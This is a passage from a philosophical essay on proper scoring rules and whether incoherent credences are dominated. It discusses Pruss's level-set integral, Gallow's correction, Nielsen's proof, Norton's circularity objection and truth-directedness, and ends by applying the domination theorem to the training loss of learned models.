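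−rⱼ / √(r₁² + … + rₙ²)

This is the spherical score. For a coin, it gives the following losses.

| Reports for heads and tails | Length of the vector | Loss on heads | Loss on tails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 and 0.6 | 0.849 | −0.707 | −0.707 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.707 | −0.707 | −0.707 |
| 0.6 and 0.4 | 0.721 | −0.832 | −0.555 |

Under the Brier score, 0.5 and 0.5 dominates 0.6 and 0.6. Under the score considered here, the two pairs tie, because they lie on the same line from the origin and the loss depends only on the direction of that line. Two different coherent pairs never lie on the same line from the origin, since the reports in each must sum to 1, so the score distinguishes them. Someone who thinks the coin is fair expects a loss of −0.707 from reporting 0.5 and 0.5, and −0.693 from reporting 0.6 and 0.4.

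### The correction

Pruss first presented this score as a counterexample to the domination theorem. He took it to be strictly proper but not additive, and concluded that the theorem fails without additivity. He also gave a cruder example, which modifies any strictly proper score by assigning a loss of minus infinity to every incoherent set of reports.

In the comments, Dmitri Gallow pointed out that Pruss had used "strictly proper" in the weaker sense, strictly proper among probabilities, while the theorem requires a score to be strictly proper over all reports. The crude example fails that condition because, under every probability distribution, an incoherent set of reports has an infinitely better expected score than the distribution's own probabilities. The spherical score fails it because of the ties. Someone who reports 0.5 and 0.5 expects 0.6 and 0.6 to do just as well. Pruss agreed,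 and the post now opens with a note that it uses the wrong concept.

Gallow also showed that the theorem fails under the weaker meaning, even for additive scores. Suppose a score adds up the Brier losses for single outcomes and ignores all other events. In a race between three horses, one forecaster reports 1/3 for each horse and 2/3 for each pair of horses. Another reports 1/3 for each horse and 0 for each pair. The second forecaster is incoherent, but both forecasters have the same loss whichever horse wins.

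The correction removes Pruss's claim to have refuted the theorem, but the calculation about twins still stands. The dispute does not depend on additivity, since later proofs do not require it for continuous scores that are strictly proper over all reports. *The Dialectics of Accuracy Arguments for Probabilism*, also by Pruss, reviews these proofs and then argues against strict propriety itself. The disagreement is about whether a score must distinguish between two sets of reports that always lead to the same choice.

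### Other ways to choose with incoherent reports

It would be a weakness in Pruss's position if it depended on an agent who ignores most of her reports. His post therefore ends with a more general recipe. It allows any procedure for choosing from a menu that meets two conditions:

1. If the reports are coherent, the procedure maximizes expected utility.
2. The procedure never picks an option when another option on the menu pays more in every outcome.

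The loss is again minus the payoff of the chosen option. The first condition makes the score proper, by the same reasoning as before. The second rules out domination. A rival could have a lower loss in every outcome only if its option had a higher payoff in every outcome. The procedure would then have picked a dominated option, which the second condition forbids.

Some natural procedures fail the second condition. An earlier post, *Expected utility and inconsistent credences* (Pruss 2019), describes an agent who reports 0.01 for heads, 0.01 for tails and 1 for "heads or tails". She groups outcomes with equal payoffs before multiplying by her reports. A payment of $100 whatever happens forms a single group, so she values it at $100. She values a gamble that pays $99 on heads and $101 on tails at 0.01 × 99 + 0.01 × 101, or $2 (the post mistakenly gives $1). She would even turn down a gamble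 that pays $1,000 on heads and $1,001 on tails in favour of a certain $100.

Pruss proposed a different valuation, the level-set integral, and developed it in a journal article, *Avoiding Dutch Books despite inconsistent credences* (2021). The agent begins with the option's lowest payoff, which she will receive at least. She then moves up through the higher payoffs in order. At each step, she multiplies the increase by her report for the event that the payoff exceeds the level she is leaving. If the possible payoffs are y₁ < y₂ < … < yₘ, the value is

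y₁ + (y₂ − y₁) × report(payoff > y₁) + … + (yₘ − yₘ₋₁) × report(payoff > yₘ₋₁)

The gamble on $99 and $101 is now worth $99 + $2 × 0.01 = $99.02, close to the certain $100. When the reports are coherent, the formula gives the ordinary expected payoff.

The method needs the reports to be consistent in three ways: impossible events get 0, certain events get 1, and no event gets a higher report than an event that contains it. Pruss notes that, given the first two requirements, the third is exactly what ensures that one option has a higher value than another whenever it yields more in every outcome.

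The forecaster who reports 0.95 for heavy rain and 0.55 for any rain breaks the third requirement. She values a ticket that pays 1 in heavy rain at 0.95. She values an option that pays 1.1 in any rain and 0.1 on a dry day at 0.1 + 1 × 0.55 = 0.65, although it pays more than the ticket in every outcome. The level-set integral can therefore be used to defend some incoherent reports, but not hers.

Reports of 0.6 for heads and 0.6 for tails, with 1 for "heads or tails" and 0 for neither, meet the requirements. Suppose someone offers the agent a ticket on heads and a ticket on tails. Each ticket costs 0.55 and pays 1 if it wins.

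| Holding | Net payoff on heads | Net payoff on tails | Level-set value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ticket on heads | 0.45 | −0.55 | −0.55 + 1 × 0.6 = 0.05 |
| Ticket on tails | −0.55 | 0.45 | −0.55 + 1 × 0.6 = 0.05 |
| Both tickets | −0.10 | −0.10 | −0.10 |

She would buy either ticket by itself. Once she has one, buying the other would lower the value of her holdings from 0.05 to −0.10, so she refuses it. This follows the rule for sequential bets in Pruss (2019), *Previsions for inconsistent credences and arguments for probabilism*, which has the agent accept a new bet only if it raises the value of her holdings as a whole. Her holdings start at a value of zero and never fall below it, and any holdings that lose money in every outcome have a negative value, so no series of offers can lead her into a Dutch book.

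The usual Dutch book argument adds up the values of separate bets, so the two tickets together are worth 0.05 + 0.05 = 0.10 to her, although buying both guarantees a loss of 0.10. Pruss argues that a sensible agent with incoherent reports would assign the same value to any two portfolios that pay the same in every outcome. This is a good reply to the standard argument, because it would be strange to value a certain loss differently when it is split between two tickets.

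The level-set integral can also supply a score. If the agent with reports of 0.6 and 0.6 uses the integral to choose from the disc of options, two options tie for the highest value. One is best for coherent reports of 0.6 and 0.4, and the other for 0.4 and 0.6. Either choice gives her the same loss as a coherent forecaster, so no rival dominates her. When she weights single outcomes instead, she matches a different coherent forecaster, the one with reports of 0.5 and 0.5. An agent's loss therefore depends on both her reports and how she turns them into choices.

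### Choices made one at a time

An agent who values gambles by the level-set integral can still make choices that are certain to leave her worse off. Pruss (2020) gives an example in *A problem for Level Set Integrals*. The agent reports a probability of 1/4 for heads and 1/4 for tails. She first chooses between a certain $1 and a gamble that pays $3 on heads. She values the gamble at 3 × 1/4 = $0.75, so she takes the dollar. She then chooses between another certain $1 and a gamble that pays $3 on tails, and takes the dollar for the same reason. She ends with $2, but the two gambles together would have paid $3 however the coin landed. She would make the same second choice if she counted her first dollar, because that dollar plus the gamble on tails is worth $1.75 to her, less than the $2 from taking both dollars.

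Pruss replies that an agent who knows both offers in advance can compare complete plans. She assigns a value of $3 to taking both gambles, more than to any other plan, and has no reason to abandon that plan at either step. He compares her to a chess player who gives up a knight to take a rook on the next move. A commenter, IanS, answers that the level-set integral is interesting mainly as a test of whether rationality requires coherence, and that the failure counts against the integral on that test. Pruss concedes that a coherent agent whose payoffs add up has an advantage. As long as her choices don't affect later offers, she can decide on each offer as it comes without choosing a dominated sequence.

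The method also takes a lot of work, since it may need a report for any combination of outcomes. One coin and one die together have 12 joint outcomes and 4,096 events. IanS asked whether someone who knew her reports were inconsistent should reconcile them rather than calculate with them. Pruss accepted the point but asked about people who don't know their reports are inconsistent. The level-set integral is therefore more convincing as a way to limit the damage from undetected inconsistencies than as a reason to leave known ones in place.

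### When each report settles its own bets

The agents so far have used all the relevant reports to make one choice. Incoherent reports do much worse if each report settles its own decisions. Levinstein (2017), in *A Pragmatist's Guide to Epistemic Utility*, describes Alice, who is deciding whether to take an umbrella. If it rains, her payoff is −1 with the umbrella and −4 without it. If it stays dry, her payoff is −2 with it and 0 without it. The umbrella leaves her 3 better off in rain and 2 worse off otherwise, so she takes it if her report for rain is above 2/5. The decision is equivalent to an offer of five tickets on rain at 0.40 each.

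A score based on this decision alone is proper but not strictly proper, because reports of 0.5 and 0.9 both lead Alice to take the umbrella. She may not know what decisions she will face, however. Suppose she will be offered one ticket on an event at a price t chosen evenly at random between 0 and 1, and she buys it if her report x is above t. If the event occurs, she regrets every price from x to 1, at which she missed a gain of 1 − t. If it does not occur, she regrets every price from 0 to x, at which she wasted t. Averaged over all prices, her regret is

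- (1 − x)²/2 if the event occurs
- x²/2 if it does not

These are half the two Brier losses. If each ticket pays 2 and costs 2t, the average regret is exactly the Brier score.

Schervish (1989), in *A General Method for Comparing Probability Assessors*, showed that the same method covers proper scores in general, extending work from 1966 by Shuford and others, according to *Information, Divergence and Risk for Binary Experiments* (2009). Let w(t) be the weight on decisions that turn on the price t. Apart from some technical conditions, every proper score for a single event can be written as

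- ∫ₓ¹ (1 − t) w(t) dt if the event occurs
- ∫₀ˣ t w(t) dt if it does not

up to terms that do not depend on the report. Conversely, any weighting of this kind gives a proper score. The score is strictly proper if every interval of prices has some positive weight, because two different reports then always lead to different decisions at some prices that matter.

| Score for a single event | Weight w(t) | Prices that matter most |
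|---|---|---|
| Brier | 2 | All equally |
| Logarithmic | 1 / (t(1 − t)) | Near 0 and 1 |
| Spherical | 1 / (2t² − 2t + 1)^(3/2) | Near one half |

Levinstein interprets the weight at each price as the likelihood of facing a decision at that price multiplied by the decision's expected stakes. For the risk of a house fire, reports of 0.01 and 0.0001 lead to very different insurance decisions, so a suitable score resembles the logarithmic score near 0. The resemblance ends at extremely low probabilities, because few decisions depend on the difference between one in a million and one in ten million. For rain, most decisions depend on whether the probability is above or below about one half, so the spherical score is a better approximation.

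### How domination returns

When there are several events and each report is used only for bets on its own event, the total loss is an additive score. If every price is possible for every event, each term is strictly proper, so by the theorem of Predd and colleagues, every incoherent set of reports is dominated by a coherent one. In *Degrees of Incoherence, Dutch Bookability & Guidance Value*, Konek credits this reasoning to Pettigrew and uses it to argue that incoherent credences are needlessly bad at guiding action.

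In the coin example, suppose that tickets on heads and on tails are offered at the same random price t, and that each report determines whether the agent buys the corresponding ticket. An agent with reports of 0.6 and 0.6 makes the same choices as an agent with reports of 0.5 and 0.5 unless t is between 0.5 and 0.6. At those prices, the first agent buys both tickets and loses 2t − 1 for certain, while the second buys neither. Averaged over all prices from 0 to 1, this loss is 0.01, which is the whole gap between their average regrets of 0.26 and 0.25, whichever way the coin lands. The reports of 0.6 are therefore dominated only because of Dutch books that the level-set agent would have refused.

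With the spherical score, the result also changes when the events are scored separately. Pruss's version divides by the length of the vector formed by the reports for heads and tails, so reports of 0.6 and 0.6 tie with 0.5 and 0.5. The additive version scores each report x separately, using the length of the vector (x, 1 − x). Reports of 0.6 and 0.6 then have a total loss of −0.832 − 0.555 = −1.387 on either result, and are dominated by 0.5 and 0.5, which have a loss of −1.414. The versions differ here even though, for coherent reports on the coin, the additive loss is simply twice Pruss's.

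The range of prices also matters, so separate settlement is not enough. Konek gives the example of Joshua, who reports 0.2 for heads and 0.2 for tails and must choose between two options. The first pays 3 on heads and 4 on tails, while the second pays −1 on heads and 6 on tails. The first is better if the probability of heads is above 1/3. If Joshua uses his report for heads, he treats the probability of tails as 0.8 and takes the second option. If he uses his report for tails, he treats the probability of heads as 0.8 and takes the first.

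If we score each report by the choice it leads to, his total regret is 4 on heads and 2 on tails. Coherent reports would make both choices the same, so the total regret would be either 0 on heads and 4 on tails, or 8 on heads and 0 on tails. Neither result dominates his. Coherent reports dominate incoherent ones only when the bets cover enough prices. In the coin example, reports of 0.6 and 0.6 would again tie with 0.5 and 0.5 if no ticket were priced between 0.5 and 0.6.

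The domination also holds only on average over prices. If a ticket on heads costs 0.55 and one on tails 0.30, the agent with reports of 0.6 and 0.6 buys both and gains 0.15 for certain. The agent with reports of 0.5 and 0.5 buys only the ticket on tails and loses 0.30 if the coin lands heads. Anyone making the argument must therefore explain where the weights on prices come from. Konek suggests that they might reflect the chance that the agent will face each decision, her beliefs about that chance, or how much she cares about the decision. He doubts that how much she cares gives her a good reason to prefer one set of reports, since she might care most about decisions she will never face. Levinstein avoids part of this problem by assuming that the agent is coherent, based on Dutch book arguments. He therefore explains why a coherent agent would use a strictly proper score, but doesn't provide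 independent support for coherence.

Whether separate settlement is realistic depends on who uses the reports. A weather service might give its report for rain to one customer and its report for no rain to another, and the additive score suits that case well because neither customer sees the other's bets. But a single agent can consider her bets together, and many of her decisions depend on several reports at once. Levinstein recognises that adding up losses requires a way to assign each decision to one event. For example, if a person would take an umbrella for either rain or snow, he treats her choice as a bet on "rain or snow". More generally, he groups all the states in which an action is the better choice.

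This works when the action gains the same amount in each of those states. The market trader, however, gains 1 by opening in light rain and 4 by opening on a dry day. She cannot work out her expected gain from a single report for "no heavy rain", because she also needs to know how likely each of the two outcomes is.

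## Whether strict propriety must cover incoherent reports

### One coin under three scores

Gallow's correction showed that the domination theorem needs a score that is strictly proper over all reports, but Pruss's decision-based score is strictly proper only among probabilities. The table uses a coin toss to show why this difference matters, comparing reports of 0.6 for heads and 0.6 for tails with reports of 0.5 for each. The loss for each pair is the same whether the coin lands heads or tails.

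| Score | Loss of 0.6 and 0.6 | Loss of 0.5 and 0.5 | Pair with the lower loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minus the log of the report for the actual outcome | 0.511 | 0.693 | Incoherent |
| Spherical, over both reports together | −0.707 | −0.707 | Neither |
| Brier, summed over both reports | 0.52 | 0.50 | Coherent |

All three scores are strictly proper among probabilities, and they disagree only about the incoherent pair.

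The logarithmic score in the table depends only on the report for the actual outcome, so raising every report always improves the score. Pettigrew (2022), in *Accuracy-First Epistemology Without Additivity*, points out that a forecaster who reports 1 for every outcome gets a better score, whichever outcome occurs, than anyone who reports less than 1 for each. One repair is to use the additive version, which also adds a loss of −ln(1 − x) for a report x on an event that does not occur. Another is Pettigrew's "enhanced log score", which adds every report to the loss. Under the enhanced score, the incoherent pair loses 0.511 + 1.2 = 1.711 and the coherent pair loses 0.693 + 1 = 1.693.

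A score can also penalise some incoherence but not all of it. For example, Gallow's Brier score over single outcomes penalises reports of 0.6 for heads and 0.6 for tails, but it does not depend on the report for "heads or tails".

Strict propriety among probabilities therefore puts no limit on the losses of incoherent sets, because it compares coherent sets only with each other. A score could reward incoherence without limit or impose a fixed penalty for it. Pruss mentions the simplest such penalty, a score of 0 for every coherent set and 1 for every incoherent set. Every coherent set then dominates every incoherent one, but nobody who doubted the value of coherence would accept this score as a measure of accuracy.

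The dome-shaped graph from the additive proof also shows what strict propriety over all reports adds. Each line now gives the expected loss of a whole set of reports, running from its loss on tails to its loss on heads, and the lines of the coherent sets form the dome. The stronger condition requires the line of every incoherent set to stay above the dome along its whole length. The line for reports of 0.6 on heads and 0.6 on tails is flat. It passes 0.02 above the top of the dome under the Brier score, touches the top under the spherical score, and cuts through the dome under the logarithmic score.

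### Domination without additivity

After Gallow's correction, Pruss asked in the comments on his post whether this stronger condition would give domination without additivity. He first thought an example in one of his older posts showed that it would not, but then noticed that the example was discontinuous. For continuous scores, the condition is enough. If there are finitely many outcomes, and a score is strictly proper over all reports with losses that change continuously with the reports, then for every incoherent set, some coherent set has a lower loss in every outcome, whether or not the score is additive.

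Pettigrew gives a non-additive score that meets these conditions. It applies the tangent formula from the additive proof to a single convex function of all the reports, ln(1 + Σeʳ), where the sum runs over every report r. The penalty for one report therefore depends on the others. If we count only the reports for heads and tails, the incoherent pair has a loss of −1.4572 and the coherent pair −1.4580. The difference is tiny, but the coherent pair has the lower loss in both outcomes.

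For a coin, the graph almost proves the theorem. The line of an incoherent set lies above the dome everywhere, so the gap between them is smallest at some probability p. If p is strictly between 0 and 1 and the dome is smooth there, the dome and the line have the same slope at p. The coherent forecaster who reports p has the dome's tangent at p as her line. This tangent is parallel to the incoherent line and below it, so her loss is lower by the same amount on heads and on tails. If the gap is smallest at an end of the graph, her line is lower by that gap at that end and by at least as much at the other. With more outcomes, planes replace the lines.

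Pettigrew announced the theorem, but his proof was wrong, as Nielsen explains in *On the Best Accuracy Arguments for Probabilism*. The height of the gap at p is the expected excess loss of the incoherent reports under p. Pettigrew claimed that this excess loss is a strictly convex function of p and inferred that it has a minimum. Infinite losses can make the claim false. The inference also fails, because a strictly convex function can jump upwards at an endpoint and so have no minimum. Nielsen's example equals (x − 1)² for x below 1 and equals 1 at x = 1, so it gets arbitrarily close to 0 without reaching it.

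Pettigrew also mistakenly concluded that the coherent rival does strictly better in outcomes where the incoherent reports have an infinite loss. The rival's loss might be infinite in those outcomes as well.

Nielsen repaired the first step by showing that the excess loss can jump downwards at a limit but never upwards, which guarantees a minimum. He handled the infinite losses by adjusting the rival through mixing, much as Predd and colleagues had done. If all losses are finite, as under the Brier score, the excess loss is continuous and the repair is easy. Pruss (2021), in *Proper Scoring Rules and Domination*, found a different, geometric proof at about the same time.

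Nielsen's theorem also assumes less than Pettigrew's. The score must be continuous only on coherent reports, and it need only be quasi-strictly proper, which allows other coherent reports to tie with the forecaster's own in expected score. These weaker assumptions make the theorem more general, but they do little for the philosophical argument. A score that gives every incoherent report a penalty of 1 and every coherent report a penalty of 0 is already quasi-strictly proper. Pruss sees no reason to require quasi-strict propriety, apart from the reasons for requiring strict propriety, unless one already objects to incoherent reports.

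### What continuity contributes

Without continuity, the dome can have a corner, and the proof fails there. Pruss constructs a score that amounts to the spherical score plus a bonus of 1 for putting the higher probability on the actual outcome. A forecaster who reports 0.5 for both heads and tails gets the bonus only on heads, so her losses are −1.707 on heads and −0.707 on tails. A forecaster who leans very slightly towards tails loses about −0.707 on heads and −1.707 on tails.

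If every incoherent set gets a loss of −1.2 on both heads and tails, the score is strictly proper over all reports, because every probability distribution expects a loss of at most −1.207 from its own reports. Yet no coherent set dominates an incoherent one. A coherent forecaster who gets the bonus on heads has a loss of at least −0.707 on tails, and every other coherent forecaster gets the bonus on tails and has a loss of at least −0.707 on heads. The incoherent sets' flat line at −1.2 passes just above the corner of the dome, and no coherent forecaster has a line parallel to it.

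Pruss then worked out how much continuity the theorem needs. Each coherent set corresponds to a point whose coordinates are its losses in the different outcomes. If all the losses are finite, quasi-strict propriety guarantees domination exactly when these points come arbitrarily close to every part of their convex hull's boundary that faces towards lower losses. In the example with the bonus, that part of the boundary includes a straight segment from (−1.707, −0.707) to (−0.707, −1.707), and no coherent set's point lies between its ends. When some losses are infinite, a further condition applies to the expected losses near them.

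Some discontinuous scores pass this test. One example is the Brier score with a large or infinite penalty added whenever a coherent forecaster gave probability 0 to the outcome that occurs. Pruss suggests justifying the penalty on the ground that conditioning on later evidence of positive probability cannot undo such an error. The score jumps at every coherent set of probabilities that contains a zero, but nearby coherent sets without zeros keep their Brier losses and can still dominate the incoherent ones.

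Whether an accuracy score should be continuous is open to dispute. Pruss suggests that accuracy might jump when a credence in a truth becomes high enough to count as knowledge, or when someone becomes certain of a falsehood. These jumps resemble the belief threshold that Pettigrew used to block domination for Cleo. Continuity is easier to defend for a forecasting tournament, where an entrant would reasonably object to losing half a point over a change in the sixth decimal place of her forecast.

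### How decision-based scores avoid the theorem

Non-additive scores can satisfy Nielsen's theorem, so non-additivity alone does not explain why Pruss's decision-based score fails to give domination. His score on the disc of options is continuous on coherent reports, so by the theorem it would give domination if, under every distribution, every incoherent set had a strictly worse expected score than the distribution's own reports. Under some distribution, an incoherent set must therefore have an expected score at least as good as that of the distribution's own reports, as in the spherical tie in the table.

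The same happens with any closed and bounded menu that, like the disc, contains every average of its options. If no other option on such a menu beats a given option in every outcome, that option minimizes expected loss under at least one distribution. So an incoherent agent who avoids dominated options always chooses something that a coherent agent with that distribution could also choose, and their expected losses under it are equal.

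With a short menu, an incoherent agent can also avoid being dominated by a coherent one. Suppose the level-set agent who reports 1/4 for heads and 1/4 for tails must choose between a certain $1, a gamble that pays $3 on heads, and a gamble that pays $3 on tails. She again takes the dollar. No coherent agent would, because a coherent agent always values one of the gambles at $1.50 or more. Under every distribution, the incoherent agent's expected payoff is strictly lower than that of the coherent agent who reports that distribution. Yet no coherent agent does better in both outcomes, since each gamble pays nothing in one of them. Here the loss of coherent agents jumps at a probability of one half, where they switch from one gamble to the other. Coherent agents on the same side of one half also get the same score, so the score isn't strictly proper even among coherent reports.

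In both cases, the score is not strictly proper over all reports. When each report settles its own bets at every possible price, the score is strictly proper over all reports again, and incoherent reports are dominated again. The remaining dispute is whether a good score must be strictly proper over all reports.

### Norton's charge of circularity

Norton (2017), in *Circularity in the Scoring Rule Vindication of Probabilities*, argues that strict propriety favours probabilities from the start. His main evidence comes from changing the exponent in the Brier score, so that a report x loses (1 − x)ⁿ if its event occurs and xⁿ if it does not. If all three horses in a race are given the same report, the loss is the same whichever horse wins. The table gives the report that minimises this loss.

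| Exponent n | Best equal report for each horse | Sum of the three reports |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.200 | 0.600 |
| 2 | 0.333 | 1.000 |
| 2.01 | 0.335 | 1.005 |
| 3 | 0.414 | 1.243 |

With three horses and an exponent of 3, reports of 0.414 for each horse dominate the coherent reports of 1/3. With 28 horses and an exponent of 4, the best equal report is 1/4 for each horse, so the reports sum to 7 instead of 1. Norton concludes that little about coherence follows from accuracy alone, and that the result comes from the choice of score.

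His calculations also support a reply. He shows that, for any exponent n above 1, the dominating reports sum to 1 after each report x is converted to xⁿ⁻¹ / (xⁿ⁻¹ + (1 − x)ⁿ⁻¹). With an exponent of 3, for example, 0.414 converts to 1/3. This kind of transformation appears in Lindley's theorem, so these scores favour probabilities written on a different scale. The results therefore vary less than the table suggests, although the reply doesn't show that reports must obey the axioms on their original scale.

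Norton's second complaint is that strictly proper scores reward incoherent people for lying. Suppose someone's true credences are 0.6 for heads and 0.6 for tails. She multiplies the Brier loss in each outcome by her credence in that outcome and adds the products. Reporting her true credences gives a total of 0.624, while reporting 0.5 for each gives a lower total of 0.600, so she should conceal her incoherence. But this conclusion depends on how she calculates. Her method of weighting single outcomes, which was also the first that Pruss considered, always ranks reports the same way for credences of 0.6 and 0.6 as for credences of 0.5 and 0.5.

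Strictly proper scores are also rare among the scores one might write down. Once we choose the penalty for an event that does not occur, strict propriety fixes the penalty for one that does, up to a constant. For instance, a penalty of x³ must be paired with x³ − 1.5x² + 1 rather than the symmetric (1 − x)³. Norton takes this as evidence of fine-tuning. That would be worrying if the tuning served only to produce the theorem, but its older purpose is to remove the incentive to misreport. Under the symmetric cubic score, a person who gives each horse a chance of 1/3 expects a lower penalty from reporting a different number.

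Norton accepts that purpose when everyone's credences are already probabilities, but he objects to using the same scores to prove that credences must be probabilities. He adds that any deductive proof of coherence must contain its conclusion in its premises. This objection is so general that it would count against every valid argument. It carries weight here only if strict propriety has no independent support.

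### The immodesty argument

Joyce's 2009 argument offers such support. Joyce treats every probability distribution as permissible, because any of them might match the known chances. He also requires permissible credences to be "immodest", meaning that a person who holds them doesn't expect any other set to be more accurate. If she did, she would have a reason to switch without learning anything new.

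Norton replies that a score should then accommodate other credences equally. He compares the demand to asking that first-class passengers have places in the lifeboat, which seems harmless until they fill the boat and everyone else drowns. But he doubts that anyone can say what immodesty means for an incoherent person, because she has no proper expectation of her own accuracy. If she weights two outcomes by 0.6 each, she values a guaranteed payment of 1 at 1.2. He writes that the analysis stalls at this point.

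Even for coherent people, the argument supports propriety better than strict propriety. If a person's reports tie with a rival's in expected score, she has no accuracy-based reason to switch, but the score does not penalize switching either. Defenders of strict propriety say that it should, since she has no new evidence. Pruss gives two answers. First, if more than one prior is rational, she might be free to choose a different one and update it on the evidence she already has. Second, if such switches are irrational, a separate rule could prohibit them, so the score would not have to.

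### Four claims that cannot all be true

Pruss uses the level-set integral to restart the analysis that Norton thought had stalled. An agent with suitable incoherent reports can use it to value any list of payoffs, including minus the losses that a score assigns in each outcome. She can therefore ask whether she prefers someone else's reports to her own. This gives propriety a meaning for her as well, and Pruss shows that the following four claims are then incompatible:

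1. Anyone with rationally permissible reports prefers an option that pays more in every outcome.
2. Some incoherent reports are rationally permissible.
3. Nobody with permissible reports prefers, by her own way of valuing options, the score of any other reports to the score of her own.
4. For every incoherent set of reports, some coherent set has a lower loss in every outcome.

By the second claim, some incoherent set of reports is permissible. By the fourth, some coherent set has a lower loss than this one in every outcome. By the first, the person with the incoherent reports prefers the coherent set's losses, which contradicts the third.

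The Brier score illustrates the conflict. An agent who reports 0.6 for heads and 0.6 for tails values her own reports at −0.52 and reports of 0.5 and 0.5 at −0.50. Reports of 0.6 and 0.4 would lose 0.32 on heads and 0.72 on tails, so their value under the level-set integral is −0.72 + 0.40 × 0.6 = −0.48. She prefers both coherent pairs to her own, so the Brier score is not proper for her.

Defenders of coherence can answer by rejecting the second claim, but the accuracy argument was supposed to persuade people who accept that claim. Such a person finds propriety plausible because she thinks permissible credences should be immodest, and for her the same reason supports the third claim. She then has grounds to reject the fourth claim, along with any extra conditions on the score that imply it. This sharpens Norton's charge by specifying which broader principle strict propriety conflicts with.

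The first three claims are compatible. Pruss proves that any bounded proper score on coherent reports extends to all reports in a way that satisfies the third claim for level-set agents. The extension gives each permissible incoherent set the losses that its owner would choose from those available to coherent forecasters, or from limits of those losses. With the Brier score, the agent with 0.6 and 0.6 gets the losses of either 0.6 and 0.4 or 0.4 and 0.6, and a fixed rule breaks the tie.

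But any extension of the Brier score that is proper for level-set agents must score some reports equally even when one is closer to the truth. Suppose a level-set agent reports 0.6 for heads and 0.3 for tails. When an option pays more on heads, she never uses her report for tails, so she values the option exactly as a forecaster who reports 0.6 and 0.4 does. The extended score must therefore give them the same losses. Yet if the coin lands tails, the coherent forecaster has the better report for tails and an equally good one for heads. Equal losses are reasonable for a measure of how well people choose, since the difference never affects the choice, but they are hard to accept for a measure of closeness to the truth.

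### From truth-directedness to strict propriety

This case violates strict truth-directedness, the principle that one set of reports has a lower loss than another if it is closer to the truth on at least one event and no further from it on any. Campbell-Moore and Levinstein, in *Strict Propriety is Weak*, call this principle "non-negotiable". They agree that the main argument for strict propriety supports only ordinary propriety, but show that propriety, truth-directedness and additivity together imply strict propriety.

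The graph of expected losses for a single event shows why the result holds. Suppose someone with belief p expects the same loss from reporting x as from reporting p. The line for x then touches the dome at both x and p, so the dome must be straight between them. Every report between x and p shares this line and therefore has the same two losses. But truth-directedness requires a higher report to have a lower loss if the event occurs, so the tie is impossible. Additivity extends the conclusion from one event to the whole set, because one can change a single report without changing the others.

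This argument is better than the one from immodesty because it assumes that greater accuracy earns a better score, not that incoherent reports are impermissible. But it also needs additivity. Pruss (2022), in *Truth-directedness and propriety of scoring rules does not imply strict propriety*, gives a counterexample without it. His score replaces the reports for heads and tails with the nearest pair that sums to 1, then applies the Brier score. Raising the report for heads raises the corrected report for heads, so the score is strictly truth-directed. It is also proper. But reports of 0.6 and 0.6 are corrected to 0.5 and 0.5 before scoring, so the two pairs always get the same score and neither dominates the other. A tournament organiser who corrected inconsistent entries before grading them would be using a score of this kind.

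The argument therefore depends on whether a report's overall accuracy must be the sum of its accuracy on each event. Pruss's main case against additivity concerns Bob's age, which is a whole number from 0 to 140. Alice reports 0.9 for 77 and 0.1 for 78. Darin reports 0.9 for 27 and 0.1 for 28. Both report 0 for every other single age, and they give the same probability to every event that covers several ages. If Bob is 76, Alice seems more accurate, and if he is 26, Darin does. But they disagree only about the events that he is 27, 28, 77 or 78, and all four are false in both cases. An additive score therefore gives the same difference between their losses whether Bob is 76 or 26, so it cannot favour Alice in one case and Darin in the other.

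For coherent forecasters, an additive score can handle such cases by giving extra weight to events that cover neighbouring ages, such as "76, 77 or 78". The example works only because Alice's and Darin's reports are incoherent and agree on all those events. One might reply that Alice's reports contain no information that places Bob near 77 rather than exactly at 77 or 78. The intuition that she is closer may come from reading a coherent opinion into her numbers.

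Pettigrew once defended additivity by arguing that a person's credences are a collection of separate states, but he now allows that some features of the whole collection might matter to its accuracy. He also notes that additivity is natural when the loss is an amount of some commodity and each extra unit matters equally, because the total loss is then the sum of the individual losses. Predd and colleagues studied losses of this kind.

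Pruss also questions truth-directedness. In his example, a person has credence 0.5 in heads and 0.5 in tails for a fair coin. A head injury then lowers her credence in tails to 0.49 and leaves her credence in heads unchanged. Her Brier loss falls from 0.50 to about 0.49 if the coin lands heads and rises to about 0.51 if it lands tails. If it lands heads, her credences are closer to the truth than before, but Pruss doubts that she is better off. This objection is weaker than the one from Bob's age, because one can say that she became more accurate by luck without saying that her reasoning improved.

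### Exempting some probability distributions

A sceptic about coherence can also dispute the assumption that every probability distribution is rationally permissible. Some philosophers hold that no possible outcome should have probability 0, which would make it impermissible to be certain of heads. The immodesty argument would then not apply to a report of that certainty, and a score may let other reports tie with it.

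Pruss uses a contrived score to show that the accuracy argument needs strict propriety at every distribution, because exempting even one can leave incoherent reports undominated. The score is the Brier score for coherent reports, but it gives every incoherent report the losses of certainty in heads, which are 0 on heads and 2 on tails. It is still proper and continuous on coherent reports, and it is strict at every distribution except certainty in heads. No rival dominates an incoherent report, because none can have a loss below 0 on heads. The ban on zero probabilities has its own drawback, since ordinary conditioning gives probability 0 to whatever the evidence rules out.

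A more pessimistic response is to accept all the proposed conditions and conclude that no score measures accuracy where incoherent reports are permissible. Pruss compares this to his finding that no strictly proper score with ordinary numerical losses exists for finitely additive probabilities on all subsets of an infinite set of outcomes. He grants that the accuracy argument is still more persuasive to someone who is confident that every probability distribution is permissible but has no firm view about incoherent reports. If she also finds strict propriety and continuity plausible, she gives up little by resolving the conflict in favor of permitting only coherent reports.

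## Whether a training loss registers incoherence

### The favourable case

A learned model uses numerical parameters to turn an input into reports. Training adjusts these parameters to lower the average loss over many examples, each of which pairs an input with labels that record what happened. The domination theorem compares sets of reports one outcome at a time, while training depends only on average loss. The projection inequality of Predd and colleagues connects the two.

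Let f be the model's reports on several related events for one input, and let π be their coherent projection, whose loss is lower by at least D(π, f) in every outcome. Its expected loss is therefore lower by at least the same amount, whatever the true probabilities are. Because the score is proper, the true probabilities p have an expected loss no higher than that of π. It follows that

expected loss of f − expected loss of p ≥ D(π, f)

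The left-hand side is the excess loss, so a model's excess loss is never smaller than the divergence between its reports and their coherent projection. If nothing restricts the reports, a model minimizes its expected loss by reporting the true probabilities for every input. Both sides are then zero and the model is coherent. These results hold when the loss sums continuous, strictly proper terms covering every related event on each example, and the labels for all the events come from a single probability distribution over the outcomes.

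The bound holds for each input, so it also holds on average over inputs. For an event and its negation under the Brier score, D(π, f) is s²/2, where s is the difference between the sum of the two reports and 1. An average excess loss of 0.01 therefore allows a root-mean-square difference of up to about 0.14.

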